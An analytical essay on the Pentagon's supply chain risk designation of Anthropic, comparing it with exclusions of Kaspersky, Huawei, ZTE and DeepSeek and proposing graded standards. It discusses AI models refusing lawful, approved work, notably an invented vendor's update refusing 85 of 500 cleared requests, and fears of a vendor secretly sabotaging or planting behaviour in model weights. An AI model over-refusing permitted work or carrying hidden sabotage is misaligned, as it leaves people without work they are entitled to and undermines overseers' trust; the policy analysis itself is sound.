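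The board concluded in its first three annual reports that the centre had sufficiently reduced the risks. In 2018 it could offer only "limited assurance" of this, partly because the engineers could not confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in the equipment. In 2019 the board reported that Huawei had made no real progress on these problems. One product contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, so engineers who fixed a flaw in one copy might leave it in others. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. In 2020 the board reported that the centre had found a flaw serious enough to matter nationally, which Huawei fixed. The board had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

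In January 2020 the UK government barred "high-risk vendors", including Huawei, from the sensitive core of mobile networks and from places such as military bases, and capped them at 35% of the less sensitive equipment, such as that on radio masts. These restrictions limited the damage Huawei could do if it was dishonest, so officials did not need to settle whether it was. The cap also made operators keep a second supplier.

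The policy lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States restricted the use of American technology to make chips for Huawei, which meant the company would have to find substitutes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk of future Huawei products. In July the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove the rest from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Pressure from Washington and from Conservative members of parliament probably also mattered, but the official reason was a change in what testers could verify. Nobody claimed that the Banbury engineers had caught Huawei spying.

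In 2021 Parliament gave the decision the legal basis it needed by passing the Telecommunications (Security) Act. Under the act, a minister can restrict a vendor's equipment only if doing so is necessary for national security and proportionate to its aim, and must normally consult the vendor and the operators first. In October 2022 the government used the act to designate Huawei and issue directions to 35 operators.

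Both sides in the Anthropic dispute can use the British record. The Department can point out that years of access to Huawei's source code produced only limited assurance, and that a language model has nothing as readable as source code. Anthropic can reply that Britain tested Huawei's equipment before deciding whether to exclude it. The testing gave officials facts specific to Huawei and allowed them to keep using the equipment under restrictions for years.

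Claude is easier to check than Huawei's equipment was in one respect. The Department tests the same fixed version that it then runs, whereas the engineers at Banbury had difficulty matching what they had examined to what was installed. The Department could also have adopted a British-style compromise by keeping Claude out of weapons and command systems, limiting how much of its other work depended on any one developer, and testing each new version alongside its rivals. This would have dealt with a refusal in the middle of an operation better than a testing centre alone, because a second model would already have been in place.

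The Department had good reason not to copy Britain's centre, which took years to become useful. It was fighting a war and buying a product that its makers replace every few months. But those constraints are not a reason to skip the cap, which needs no technical breakthrough.

### An Estonian test of proportionality

Estonia requires telecom operators to get permission for the equipment in their networks. The authorities refused to let the mobile operator Elisa Eesti keep using Huawei equipment indefinitely, and the company challenged the refusal. In 2024 a Tallinn court referred questions about EU law, including proportionality, to the EU Court of Justice as case C-354/24.

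EU governments are responsible for their own national security, but the Court of Justice has long held that they cannot avoid EU law just by invoking national security. A restriction on trade or property must be suitable for its purpose and go no further than necessary. This test is stricter than the American one for bills of attainder, under which a law can be harsher than necessary without counting as punishment. It is closer to the requirement in Sections 3252 and 4713 that officials rule out milder measures. The EU test would require officials to consider where the equipment sits in the network and what it can do there, as well as who made it.

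### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the AI company that most resembles these telecom vendors. After its chatbot became popular in January 2025, the US Navy told its personnel not to use it, and bureaus of the Commerce Department barred it from their devices. Several states, including Texas and New York, barred it from state devices, and Australia banned it across its federal government. The defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025 requires the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the investment fund behind it. The act also bars contractors from using such AI in their work for the Defense Department, with some exceptions.

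The argument against DeepSeek's chatbot is almost the same as the one against Kaspersky. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' information in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. An official who types a sensitive question into the app therefore gives it to a company that the Chinese government can order to hand it over. A government can justify keeping the app off its devices without proving that any information has been handed over.

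The argument is weaker for the model itself, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. An agency can download them and run the model on its own computers, where DeepSeek cannot see the questions or change the answers. China's power over the company then matters only if somebody planted a harmful behaviour before publication. Anyone can scan published weights for such behaviour, so outsiders can check DeepSeek's model for it more thoroughly than they can check Claude.

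Congress nonetheless defined the ban by developer, so it covers the model wherever it runs. The FCC's reasons for covering everything Huawei makes apply here too. A ban on one developer is simple to follow, and testing is poor at finding deliberate tampering. The American government's tests of DeepSeek's models also provide evidence about the product, which officials never published for Kaspersky. A blanket ban is defensible for military systems, but a downloaded copy poses little risk to an agency studying Chinese AI on an isolated computer.

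### What carries over to an American vendor

The table compares the facts that made the earlier exclusions persuasive.

| Exclusion | Foreign state with legal power over the vendor | Vendor's access once the product is in use | Could the vendor answer before the exclusion took legal effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, 2017 directive | Russia | Updates, and users' data sent to its servers | Yes, in writing and at a meeting |
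| Huawei, FCC subsidy rule | China | Maintenance and updates | Yes, in writing |
| China Telecom, licence | China, which also owned it | Ran the network | Yes, in writing |
| Huawei, British direction | China | Maintenance and updates | Yes, in a consultation |
| DeepSeek's own app | China | Complete, since it runs the service | No; Congress acted by statute |
| DeepSeek's model on an agency's computers | China | None | No; Congress acted by statute |
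| Anthropic, Section 4713 | None | None, though it trains the next version | No |

Foreign control is good evidence because officials can establish it from company records and published laws, without guessing at anyone's motives. It also distinguishes between vendors, since the French or American maker of a similar product is not subject to Russian orders. And it does not depend on what the vendor says about the government, so officials cannot easily use it to punish a critic. But an honest company can do little about it, as Kaspersky found.

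Anthropic has no such tie to a foreign state, and the state with legal power over it is the United States. A foreign spy could still infiltrate Anthropic, but the same is true of the companies replacing it. Without such a tie, little besides Anthropic's quarrel with the Department supports the theory that somebody will secretly poison the next version of Claude.

The other theory, that Claude may refuse lawful work, does not depend on a foreign state. The Department had the vendor's own statement of what it would not allow, a kind of evidence that American officials lacked against Kaspersky and Huawei. But the Department could read that restriction before it signed, whereas the telecom cases concerned harms that the buyer might never see.

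Some of the courts' reasoning does apply to Anthropic, and the Department can rely on it. Judges have repeatedly accepted that the government may act on a risk before any harm occurs, that debarment does not remove installed products, and that banning a whole company can be easier to administer than testing each product. But the Department cannot rely on the latitude that judges gave Congress in the bill of attainder cases, because the Constitution's Bill of Attainder Clause applies to legislatures. A Secretary who uses Section 4713 has to meet the conditions that Congress set.

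The Department could also use Tatel's observation that a burden is milder if the company can end it by correcting its behaviour. Anthropic could have accepted the disputed clause, whereas Kaspersky could not change the fact that it was a Russian company. This makes Anthropic's exclusion look less like a permanent punishment, but more like pressure to sign a contract, a purpose that neither supply chain statute mentions.

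## Whether an exclusion can be undone

Signing the disputed clause might not have ended Anthropic's exclusion, since the government said it feared tampering regardless of what the contract allowed. The legal bar on a vendor in that position may eventually expire, or an official or a court may lift it. Even then, engineers would have to reinstall any product they had removed, and customers might still remember the official warning.

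### When the bar ends

A debarred company can usually bid again within three years, but the Department's supply chain risk designation has no set end date. Section 4713 does require the agency head to review every determination once a year and to amend the exclusion promptly where appropriate. Hegseth signed his determination on 3 March 2026, so the first review should come by early March 2027.

The review clause is a weak safeguard because the agency head does not have to hear from the vendor again or explain a decision to keep the exclusion, and the reviewer may be the person who imposed it. The clause is most useful after a change of secretary, because it gives the successor a routine occasion to reverse the decision. Section 3252 has no equivalent clause.

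The Section 4713 power itself expires at the end of 2033 unless Congress extends it, as it has done once already. It is unclear whether existing exclusions would lapse too.

| Exclusion | Fixed limit | Later review | How the vendor can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debarment | Generally three years | The official must repeat the procedure to extend it | Show reform, or new owners or managers |
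| Section 3252 | None | None required | Ask the Secretary to reconsider, or sue in a district court |
| Section 4713 | None | Yearly, by the agency head | Ask the agency to reconsider, or petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice |
| EU Directive 2014/24 | Three years, or five after a conviction for a serious offence | Each buyer decides for each contract | Prove reform to the buyer |
| UK Procurement Act 2023 | Generally five years | Each buyer decides for each contract, unless a minister has listed the supplier | Prove reform to the buyer, or apply to leave the minister's list |

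### What asking for reconsideration achieved

Anthropic asked the Department to reconsider, and Hegseth refused on 3 June. The request could have complicated Anthropic's lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit has long held that a company cannot ask an agency to reconsider a decision and challenge it in court at the same time, because the request means the decision is not yet final for that company. Anthropic had gone to court on 9 March, and the Department had still not answered the request when the judges heard argument on 19 May.

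Two days later the judges ordered more briefs. According to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026), the government reported in its reply that the Defense Department had refused to reconsider. It also asked the court not to dismiss the case as premature, since everyone had already put so much work into it. The risk of such a dismissal explains why Anthropic filed a second petition, No. 26-1162, covering the refusal. The D.C. Circuit docket shows that the judges joined the two cases on 24 June and took another round of briefs, which Judge Henderson thought unnecessary.

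Anthropic therefore gained nothing from reconsideration and lost the argument that it had not been given an earlier hearing. If other vendors ask for reconsideration, the agency can use the request to repair its own failure to hear them first, but if they don't ask, government lawyers can say that they passed up the chance to be heard.

### Regaining eligibility through reform

European law gives excluded companies a clearer way back. Directive 2014/24, which governs most public purchasing in the European Union, lets a company avoid exclusion by proving that it has become reliable again. Lawyers call this self-cleaning. The company must show that it has:

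- paid compensation for the harm it caused, or undertaken to pay it
- explained the facts fully and cooperated with investigators
- changed its staff, organisation or technical controls enough to prevent a repeat

The buyer weighs the company's corrective steps against the seriousness of the misconduct. It cannot exclude the company if the steps are sufficient, and must give its reasons if they are not.

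Self-cleaning can require a company to hand over evidence that could be used against it. Vossloh Laeis, a German maker of railway track parts, had belonged to a cartel and wanted to keep selling to Munich's city utility, which believed the cartel had harmed it. The utility asked to see the competition authority's decision on the cartel, and the company refused. In 2018 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a buyer may ask for such a document, even though it could help the buyer sue for damages.

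Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, a buyer can exclude a supplier only if the circumstances behind the exclusion are continuing or likely to recur, and must let the supplier submit evidence on that point. A threat to national security is a possible ground for exclusion, and a minister can put a supplier on a public debarment list on that ground for specified kinds of contract. The supplier receives notice before the entry takes effect and can appeal to a court if the minister got the law wrong. It can also apply to come off the list if circumstances change.

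The British procedure shows that a government can give a supplier it considers dangerous an end date, access to a court and a way to apply for removal. The EU's defence purchasing directive, 2009/81, lets an authority exclude a company that is not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security, and the authority can rely on secret sources. The authority must act proportionately, but the directive sets no time limit and does not mention self-cleaning. A company convicted of bribery can therefore have a clearer route back to ordinary public contracts, such as those for office furniture, than an honest company that officials distrust has to contracts for military software.

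It is hard to say what Anthropic would have to fix to get the exclusion lifted. If the worry is that Claude will refuse lawful work, the company could accept the clause and let the Department test whether the model complies. If the worry is that Anthropic will secretly sabotage the next version, the company would have to prove that it has no such plan. The most it could offer is access to its training process, perhaps with an outside monitor.

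### ZTE's settlement

The United States has accepted a monitor before, for a company it had much better reason to distrust. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally sending American technology to Iran. The Commerce Department imposed a seven-year ban on American exports to ZTE but suspended it on condition that the company comply with its settlement. In April 2018 Commerce found that ZTE had falsely claimed to have disciplined the employees involved, some of whom had received full bonuses, and put the ban into effect.

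An export ban is much harsher than a purchasing exclusion because it cuts a company off from its suppliers, not just from one customer. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within weeks of the ban it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then wrote that he was working with China's president to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast". Under a settlement in June, ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put $400 million in escrow, which it would forfeit if it committed another violation. It also had to replace its board and senior managers and accept a compliance team chosen by Commerce for a ten-year term. Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July, about three months after imposing it.

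Because of the escrow and the monitors, officials did not have to trust ZTE's promises. The same arrangement could work for an AI vendor, but ZTE had admitted specific violations, so both sides knew what the monitors should look for. The president's interest in trade talks with China also probably helped ZTE more than any evidence of reform did.

The settlement lifted only the export ban. A month later Congress passed Section 889, which has kept ZTE's equipment out of federal purchasing ever since.

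### What a court victory undoes

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, reversed its exclusion by going to court. On 14 January 2021 the Department put it on an earlier version of the list that now includes Hesai, which would have barred Americans from buying its shares from mid-March. On 12 March Judge Rudolph Contreras, of the federal district court in Washington, blocked the restrictions. The Department had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a Chinese state award to its founder, which hundreds of other entrepreneurs had also received. In May the Department agreed to a court order removing Xiaomi from the list.

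Xiaomi's shares fell by about a tenth after the listing and rose sharply after the ruling. The judge acted before the main restriction took effect, so there was little to reverse and the company suffered little lasting harm. Anthropic also won an injunction within weeks, but it covered only some of the measures and came after agencies had begun removing its products.

A court that finds an agency's decision unlawful usually vacates it, so it no longer has legal force. But the court can instead order remand without vacatur, which sends the decision back to the agency while leaving it in effect. The government asked for this in California. Judge Lin applied the Ninth Circuit's test, which weighs how serious the agency's errors are against the disruption that vacatur would cause if the agency later reached the same decision lawfully. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit left a flawed environmental decision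 in place because vacating it could have delayed a power plant and caused blackouts.

The government could not show comparable harm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that its preliminary injunction had blocked the designation for more than five months without any sign of a security problem. The Department also could not have fixed the main errors by repeating the procedure, because Judge Lin had ruled that the designation and Hegseth's ban were unlawful in substance. She refused the government's request to delay her order by seven days.

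Judge Lin also granted a permanent injunction, which needed a separate justification. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court indicated that a judge should not add an injunction when vacating the agency's action solves the problem. Judge Lin thought that vacating the designation would not be enough, because the president's directive would remain in place and agencies could start carrying it out again.

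Hesai, by contrast, won its due process case but stayed on the list because the D.C. Circuit sent the listing back without vacating it. Judge Lin distinguished that ruling and the two terrorism cases from Anthropic's case because the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors in those cases.

A remand of this kind can leave the winning party waiting for years. The People's Mojahedin won its case in July 2010, but by June 2012 the State Department had still not decided whether to keep it on the terrorism list. The D.C. Circuit then gave the Secretary of State four months to act and warned that it would otherwise remove the designation itself. She lifted it that September.

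In Anthropic's petition to the full D.C. Circuit, the argument about notice has strong support in earlier cases. But winning on that alone would probably leave the designation in force while the Secretary heard the company again, and he has already refused to change his mind once. The argument that Section 4713 requires hostile intent looks harder to win, because the majority had a serious textual case against it. If it succeeded, though, it would probably end the designation, since a better procedure could not cure the error. The Department would then need evidence of hostile intent to designate the company again.

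Anthropic's win in California does not help it with the other designation. Bot Mutiny quotes the D.C. Circuit majority as having "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252, but the majority thought that definition did not control its own case. The article also cites a WIRED report that the remaining designation will stay in place indefinitely and that both rulings could face years of appeals.

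### Taking Claude out

Engineers were removing Claude while the legal dispute continued. The Department's 180-day deadline fell around the start of September. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), a Taiwanese report on an internal memo.

The Department as a whole missed its deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about a tenth of the classified work still had to move on 10 September. Michael told reporters that day that the work on Maven, a Palantir system the military uses to analyse intelligence, had moved "months ago". The BBC reported on 5 October that the Department had stopped using Claude altogether. 정 (2026) relayed that report in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* and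 attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried the BBC's story in Spanish, adds that the Department had to move its intelligence analysis on Maven to other models.

Most of the military's classified use of Claude had probably ended by 27 August, when Judge Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation. Her ruling could not restore that use and was not meant to. If the full D.C. Circuit vacated the other designation next year, the Department could buy Claude again but would not have to.

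Reinstalling Claude would be more like a new purchase, because Anthropic will have replaced the versions that the Department removed. Officials would have to test a new model and agree new terms. The technical work may be easier than the removal was, since systems that can switch between models should be able to accept one more. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, and that the Department now wants several.

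Habits may be a bigger obstacle, because staff who have rebuilt their work around other products have less reason to ask for Claude back. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, though he is not a neutral judge and the ranking of models changes every few months.

Telecom equipment is far harder to replace. In 2020 Congress provided $1.9 billion to help smaller American carriers remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. Carriers asked for about $5.6 billion, and the FCC accepted about $5 billion as reasonable, so it could pay only about 40 cents for each approved dollar. Many carriers needed extensions, and some said they could not finish without more money. Congress did not deal with the shortfall of roughly $3.1 billion until December 2024, when it let the FCC borrow the money and repay it from a later auction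 of radio frequencies.

These sums far exceed the FCC's earlier estimate of at most $960 million for its subsidy rule. The figures are not directly comparable, because the later programme covered more carriers and paid for replacements, but they suggest that officials can badly underestimate the cost of removal. For years, rural networks kept running equipment that the government considered a security threat because nobody had paid to replace it. Now that carriers have installed new equipment, few would go back to Huawei even if Congress changed its mind.

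It is unclear what removing Claude cost the Department or its contractors. Removing software doesn't require sending crews up radio masts, and the job took about seven months. But a contractor that rebuilt a product around another model will not recover that expense in court, and would have to spend more to switch back.

### Whether the harm ends with the label

The two courts differed widely on how much the exclusion hurt Anthropic. Judge Lin thought the measures threatened to cripple the company. Besides the worried customers and projected losses, she noted that investors had raised similar concerns and that many defence contractors were looking to stop relying on Claude. Trade associations told her that contracts had ended and partnerships had frozen.

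The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen and that the company still spoke freely. Judge Lin again attributed this to her injunction, and said nothing in the record suggested the company would avoid the harm if she lifted it.

In its April ruling, the D.C. Circuit saw the financial risk as limited. It accepted that some harm would be irreparable, because Anthropic could not recover its losses from the government even if it won. But it quoted Amodei's public assurance that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. He had told employees that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that its app was second in Apple's App Store.

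Amodei's words show the difficulty for a vendor in this position, which has to tell customers that the label is narrow while telling judges that it is ruinous. Anthropic could truthfully say both, because the designations covered much less than Hegseth's ban and the president's directive. The D.C. Circuit, which was considering only the Section 4713 designation, warned that the losses could become significant if other agencies followed the Department's lead.

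Later events support the D.C. Circuit's view of that designation, which stayed in force all year while Anthropic continued to grow. Judge Lin's injunction therefore cannot fully explain the company's success, although it may have reassured customers who did not distinguish between the two designations. Demand for AI was also rising quickly, so Anthropic might have grown faster without the label. The evidence for severe harm comes mostly from the weeks before the injunction, when contractors had reason to think they could lose their military work if they dealt with the company at all.

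The dispute seems to have improved Anthropic's reputation among ordinary users. Defence contractors, however, have little reason to reinstall Claude while one designation stands. Even if Anthropic won completely, they would know that the Department could issue another. The Department's immediate relisting of Hesai justifies that caution. In the California case, the government stopped enforcing its measures because of the injunction but refused to promise not to revive them. That refusal was one of Judge Lin's reasons for making the injunction permanent.

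A smaller vendor would be in a much worse position. Anthropic had millions of customers outside government and could pay for two lawsuits at once. A company that sold AI tools mainly to defence contractors could lose most of its revenue in the 180 days the Department allowed for removal, and might close before a court ruled in its favour.

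## Proposed standards for each remedy, applied to one case

A vendor that cannot survive a long lawsuit depends for protection on the rules officials must follow before they exclude it. Several proposals from 2026 would change what officials must prove, when they must hear the vendor, or how far an exclusion can extend. The main proposals do not limit how long a designation lasts.

### Two amendments in Congress

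In March 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have forbidden agencies from blacklisting a company that refuses to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it by 25 votes to 16, with only Democrats in favour, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, objected that Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI. The chairman, French Hill, worried about undercutting the government's authority. He said defence purchases will always involve uses that somebody dislikes, and that this does not make the government's decisions retaliatory.

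Hill's point defends ordinary purchasing decisions well, but the amendment dealt with blacklisting. The amendment's real weakness was its phrase about harm to US citizens. That phrase would cover mass surveillance of Americans, but an autonomous weapon used abroad might endanger no American, so half of Anthropic's dispute could have fallen outside the protection.

Representative George Whitesides, another California Democrat, offered a more detailed amendment in June, this time to the annual defence authorisation bill. The text, published by the House Armed Services Committee (2026), would rewrite Section 3252 for American suppliers and for companies that the Department's counterintelligence agency has not found to be under foreign ownership, control or influence. Before excluding such a company, the Department would have to notify it, give it an unclassified summary detailed enough to answer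 and allow 30 days for a reply. The Department would also have to record its facts and evidence, the milder options it considered and why they were not reasonably available.

The amendment would also bar the Department from using Section 3252 to exclude a company for exercising a contract right or for declining terms that a federal official proposed. If an imminent threat required immediate action, the Department could exclude the company first and notify it within three days. This exception would lift only the notice requirements, so the ban on punishing a refusal of terms would still apply in an emergency.

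The committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. It sent the full House a version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), that has a section with the same heading as Whitesides's amendment. The House and Senate still had to agree on a joint text, and it is unclear whether the final act will include the section.

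Whitesides's amendment would have made the Section 3252 designation of Anthropic very hard to defend, but it does not change Section 4713. A Secretary blocked under Section 3252 could use Section 4713 instead. Its urgency exception has no three-day limit, and on the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, the statute covers a vendor that openly restricts its product. Congress would have to amend both statutes to prevent that switch.

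The committee grouped the amendment with one from Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, that would refer companies on the Department's Chinese military list to the Federal Acquisition Security Council for possible government-wide exclusion. Together, they would give domestic suppliers more procedural protection and expose Chinese suppliers to a wider ban. That distinction is consistent with the earlier exclusions, where officials' best evidence was foreign control.

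### What the court briefs would change

The trade associations in TechNet's brief argued that the Department used the narrower of the 2018 act's two tools to get the result of the broader one, because its determination covered every Anthropic product and every Department purchase. The narrower tool, Section 4713, lets an agency act on "a single covered procurement or a class" of them. The broader tool, an exclusion or removal order, can cover everything an agency buys, but it requires officials to consult the council and weigh a list of factors about the product's safety and security.

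This is a sensible reading of how the two tools fit together, but "class" has no stated upper limit, and the Department can say that all its information technology purchases form a single class. Congress could settle the matter by requiring a Section 4713 decision to name the systems it covers. That would also help contractors. The associations explained that a contractor must ask whether Claude is involved in any of its work on a contract, and often cannot tell which lines of its software Claude helped to write.

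The America First Policy Institute would lower what officials have to prove. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) sets out the institute's position that once a company becomes "materially intertwined" with national security operations, the government may treat uncertainty, conditions and claims to a private veto as supply chain concerns. This threshold is useful because it would spare a company that merely sells office software. But a vendor usually becomes intertwined with military work under terms the government has accepted, as Anthropic did. The institute's argument therefore supports settling the terms early more than it supports designating a vendor later for holding to them.

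The D.C. Circuit's opinion also lists briefs for Anthropic from law professor Alan Rozenshtein, the right-leaning technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, and groups of former national security officials and former service secretaries. The American Civil Liberties Union also supported Anthropic. These supporters could agree that the Department should lose without agreeing on what standard should replace the current one. CCIA's and Frazier's criticisms of the ruling point towards requiring officials to prove hostile intent. Courts can read a statute narrowly in this way, but an expiry date would have to come from Congress or the agencies.

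### A graded scheme

None of these proposals covers all four remedies, but one principle could. Wider and longer exclusions should require stronger proof, earlier hearings and a more certain way for the vendor to regain eligibility. The table applies this principle.

| Remedy | What officials must show | When they hear the vendor | Reach | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-renewal or termination for convenience | A lawful reason, with no finding of fault | No hearing required | One contract | No bar, so the vendor can bid again at once |
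| Suspension | Adequate evidence of misconduct and an immediate need to act | Within 30 days after it starts | New contracts across the executive branch | 12 months, or 18 at most, unless a legal case begins |
| Debarment | Misconduct, by a preponderance of the evidence | Before the bar starts | New contracts across the executive branch | Three years at most, or earlier if the vendor reforms |
| Designation | Facts specific to the vendor, by a preponderance of the evidence, that make it riskier than the available replacements, and why milder measures would fail | Before it starts, except for a single 90-day emergency designation | Named systems, and contractors' work on them | One year, unless officials prove the case again; earlier if the facts change |

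Most of the suspension and debarment rows describe existing rules. The main change is that a notice of proposed debarment would no longer block new contracts by itself, so an official who needed to block them would have to justify a suspension. The designation row is nearly all new.

Its standard of proof applies to facts, not predictions. Officials would have to prove the facts behind their fear, such as who owns the vendor or which requests its model refused. They could then judge how dangerous those facts were, and a court could defer to that judgement. They should not have to show that sabotage is more likely than not, because a much smaller chance would be too high for a weapon. In Anthropic's case, the record of earlier refusals would have met the standard of proof, but the claim about shutting Claude down would not.

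The proposed standards would also make a designation less useful as a threat. Hegseth could set Anthropic a three-day deadline partly because officials could write the supporting memorandum afterwards. If officials first had to prove facts and hear from the company, a vendor could judge whether the threat was realistic before deciding whether to sign.

A serious objection to the principle itself is that the reach of an exclusion does not measure the danger. Removing a model from one nuclear command system affects very few contracts, yet officials might need to do it at once on thin evidence. Banning the same model from writing newsletters could affect hundreds of offices and prevent almost no harm. The scheme partly meets this objection by letting officials act on a smaller risk when the stakes are higher. It also separates the decision to act from the decision to make the action last, because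 danger justifies acting quickly but does not make weak evidence stronger three months later.

If the test for designation becomes stricter, officials may avoid designating vendors at all. An agency could instead let a vendor's contracts lapse one after another, leaving the vendor with nothing to contest. Courts can treat a coordinated refusal to contract as de facto debarment, but they need evidence of the coordination, so some vendors would probably be worse off under the stricter test. Even so, a vendor that quietly loses one agency's contracts can still sell to other agencies and to contractors, which a public security label makes much harder.

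One year may also seem too short when removing Claude took about seven months. Contractors would not rebuild their products each time a designation lapsed. Expiry would mostly help the vendor win new customers, and it would require officials to recheck whether the original facts still held.

### Measures short of exclusion

Sections 3252 and 4713 already require officials to rule out less intrusive measures, but neither section lists any. A standard list would let a court or a congressional committee check whether officials had done so.

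Freezing the version is the quickest measure. The agency keeps running the model it has tested and declines updates until they pass testing. The contract should require the vendor to support each version for a fixed time, perhaps a year, so that the agency doesn't lose technical help by freezing it. According to Constantin, a June 2026 presidential memo barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying, without government approval, a model that warfighters depend on. The memo covers a vendor that interferes with an installed model, but it is less clear that it covers a fault in an update the agency agreed to install.

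Independent testing of each update would catch many such faults. One team should run every competing model through the same tasks and keep some of the tasks secret, so that a vendor cannot train its model to pass a known test. Congress has started to set related rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a requirement for a policy on risks such as data poisoning and unauthorised access, and a second requirement for security standards in the Department's AI purchases.

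Escrow protects a buyer if the vendor collapses or stops providing support. Software companies sometimes deposit their source code with a third party, which releases it to the customer in those cases. An AI vendor could deposit its model's weights, but the agency would also need the software that runs the model and people who understand it, and the deposit would be a tempting target for thieves. Escrow doesn't protect against a hidden fault in the model, because the deposited copy would have the same fault.

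It could do more if the agreement let the agency train the released model further, since a little extra training can remove many refusals. A vendor with Anthropic's views would resist that term for the same reason Anthropic resisted the "all lawful uses" clause.

A second supplier deals with both refusals and shutdowns, whatever their cause. The agency has to pay to connect two models to its systems and train staff on both. It should also check that the models do not have the same gaps, since two developers may both train their models to refuse to help with attacks on power grids.

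The agency can also restrict what it uses a distrusted model for, allowing translation and maintenance scheduling but not targeting or command. This works well when a vendor openly objects to certain work, because the agency can base the restrictions on those objections. It offers little protection if the agency suspects sabotage, since a vendor could still ground aircraft by corrupting the maintenance schedules.

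### One update, four remedies

Suppose Larkfield, an invented American company, sells the Army a language model for planning operations and has signed a clause allowing all lawful uses. The Army tests an update on general planning work and installs it. Two weeks later, the model refuses to help staff plan a strike on a railway bridge. Engineers test the model on 500 requests that military lawyers have already approved. The old version refused 6 of them, and the new one refuses 85, mostly about attacks on railways and power stations.

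Larkfield denies that it meant to restrict the military. It says it retrained the model to stop criminals from getting help with sabotage, and that the change went too far. Outside testers confirm the refusals but cannot tell whether Larkfield meant to restrict the military, because a deliberate restriction on soldiers and an overly broad one on criminals would produce the same answers.

The Army's first step needs none of the four remedies. The Army restores the old version the same day, without any finding, and warns contractors whose products use the update. It gives Larkfield some of the refused requests, holds back the rest as a test, and asks for the training records, which are better evidence of intent than the model's answers. This step ends when a corrected version passes the test.

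**Non-renewal.** The next option falls due in September, and the Army can let it lapse without showing anything about Larkfield's motives. It records that the update did not do the work and tells Larkfield, which can bid for the next contract. If the Army wants to leave sooner, it can terminate for convenience and pay for the work done. It can also terminate for cause by showing that the product fell short of the contract, usually after giving Larkfield at least ten days to fix it. Neither kind of termination requires the Army to decide whether the refusals were deliberate.

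**Suspension.** The official needs adequate evidence of a listed cause, most likely a false statement. Larkfield's denial that it acted deliberately would qualify if it was a lie, but the Army has only a pattern that fits both deliberate and unintentional conduct. The need for immediate action is also weak, because the old version is already back in use. A suspension would probably fail. If the official imposed one anyway, the Army would have to tell Larkfield which statements it doubted and enter the suspension in the government's exclusion database, where every agency would see it. Unless legal proceedings began, the suspension would end within 12 months, or 18 with an extension.

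**Debarment.** To debar Larkfield for wilful failure to perform, the official would need to find it more likely than not that the company meant to restrict lawful military work. Test results alone do not meet that standard. A history of unsatisfactory performance is also a ground for debarment, regardless of motive. One bad update would not amount to a history, but three in a year might.

If the Army did propose debarment, it would notify Larkfield and allow 30 days for a reply. If Larkfield denied the allegations and backed its denial with specific facts, it would be entitled to a hearing. There the Army could question Larkfield's engineers and might answer the question the testers could not. Any debarment would last up to three years, and Larkfield could shorten it by replacing the managers responsible.

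**Designation.** Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of Section 4713, Larkfield may already qualify, since it trained the model to refuse and its reasons do not matter. Judge Henderson's reading would exclude the case because Larkfield had no hostile intent. Under the graded scheme, the Army could prove the refusals, but it would also have to run rival models on the same 500 requests and show that Larkfield was the riskier choice. Even if the rivals did better, the Army would have to explain why the old version and stricter testing were not enough, which it probably could not do. A designation would require notice to Larkfield and to committees of Congress, and the Army would also have to tell its contractors. The designation would end after a year under the scheme, but current law sets no end date.

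### Changing one fact

Now suppose a fund controlled by a foreign state bought Larkfield a month before the update. Or suppose the owner is still American, but an employee hands over internal messages in which managers order the restriction and tell staff to call it a mistake.

| Remedy | Original facts | Foreign state owner | Proof of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-renewal | Available | Available | Available, with a strong case for termination for cause |
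| Suspension | Probably unjustified | Probably unjustified, unless Larkfield hid the sale | Justified at once |
| Debarment | Probably unjustified after one failure | Probably unjustified, unless Larkfield hid the sale | Justified after notice and a chance to reply |
| Designation | Probably unjustified while the old version works | Justified for sensitive systems | Justified, even if the statute requires hostility or deceit |

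Foreign ownership affects the case for designation most, because the Army can prove it from company records and it distinguishes Larkfield from rivals. The owner could order a better-hidden change next time. Larkfield did nothing wrong by being bought, so the case for debarment hardly changes. The old version predates the sale, so the Army can keep using it while it finds a replacement. Larkfield also has a clear way to end the exclusion, since a new sale would remove the reason for it.

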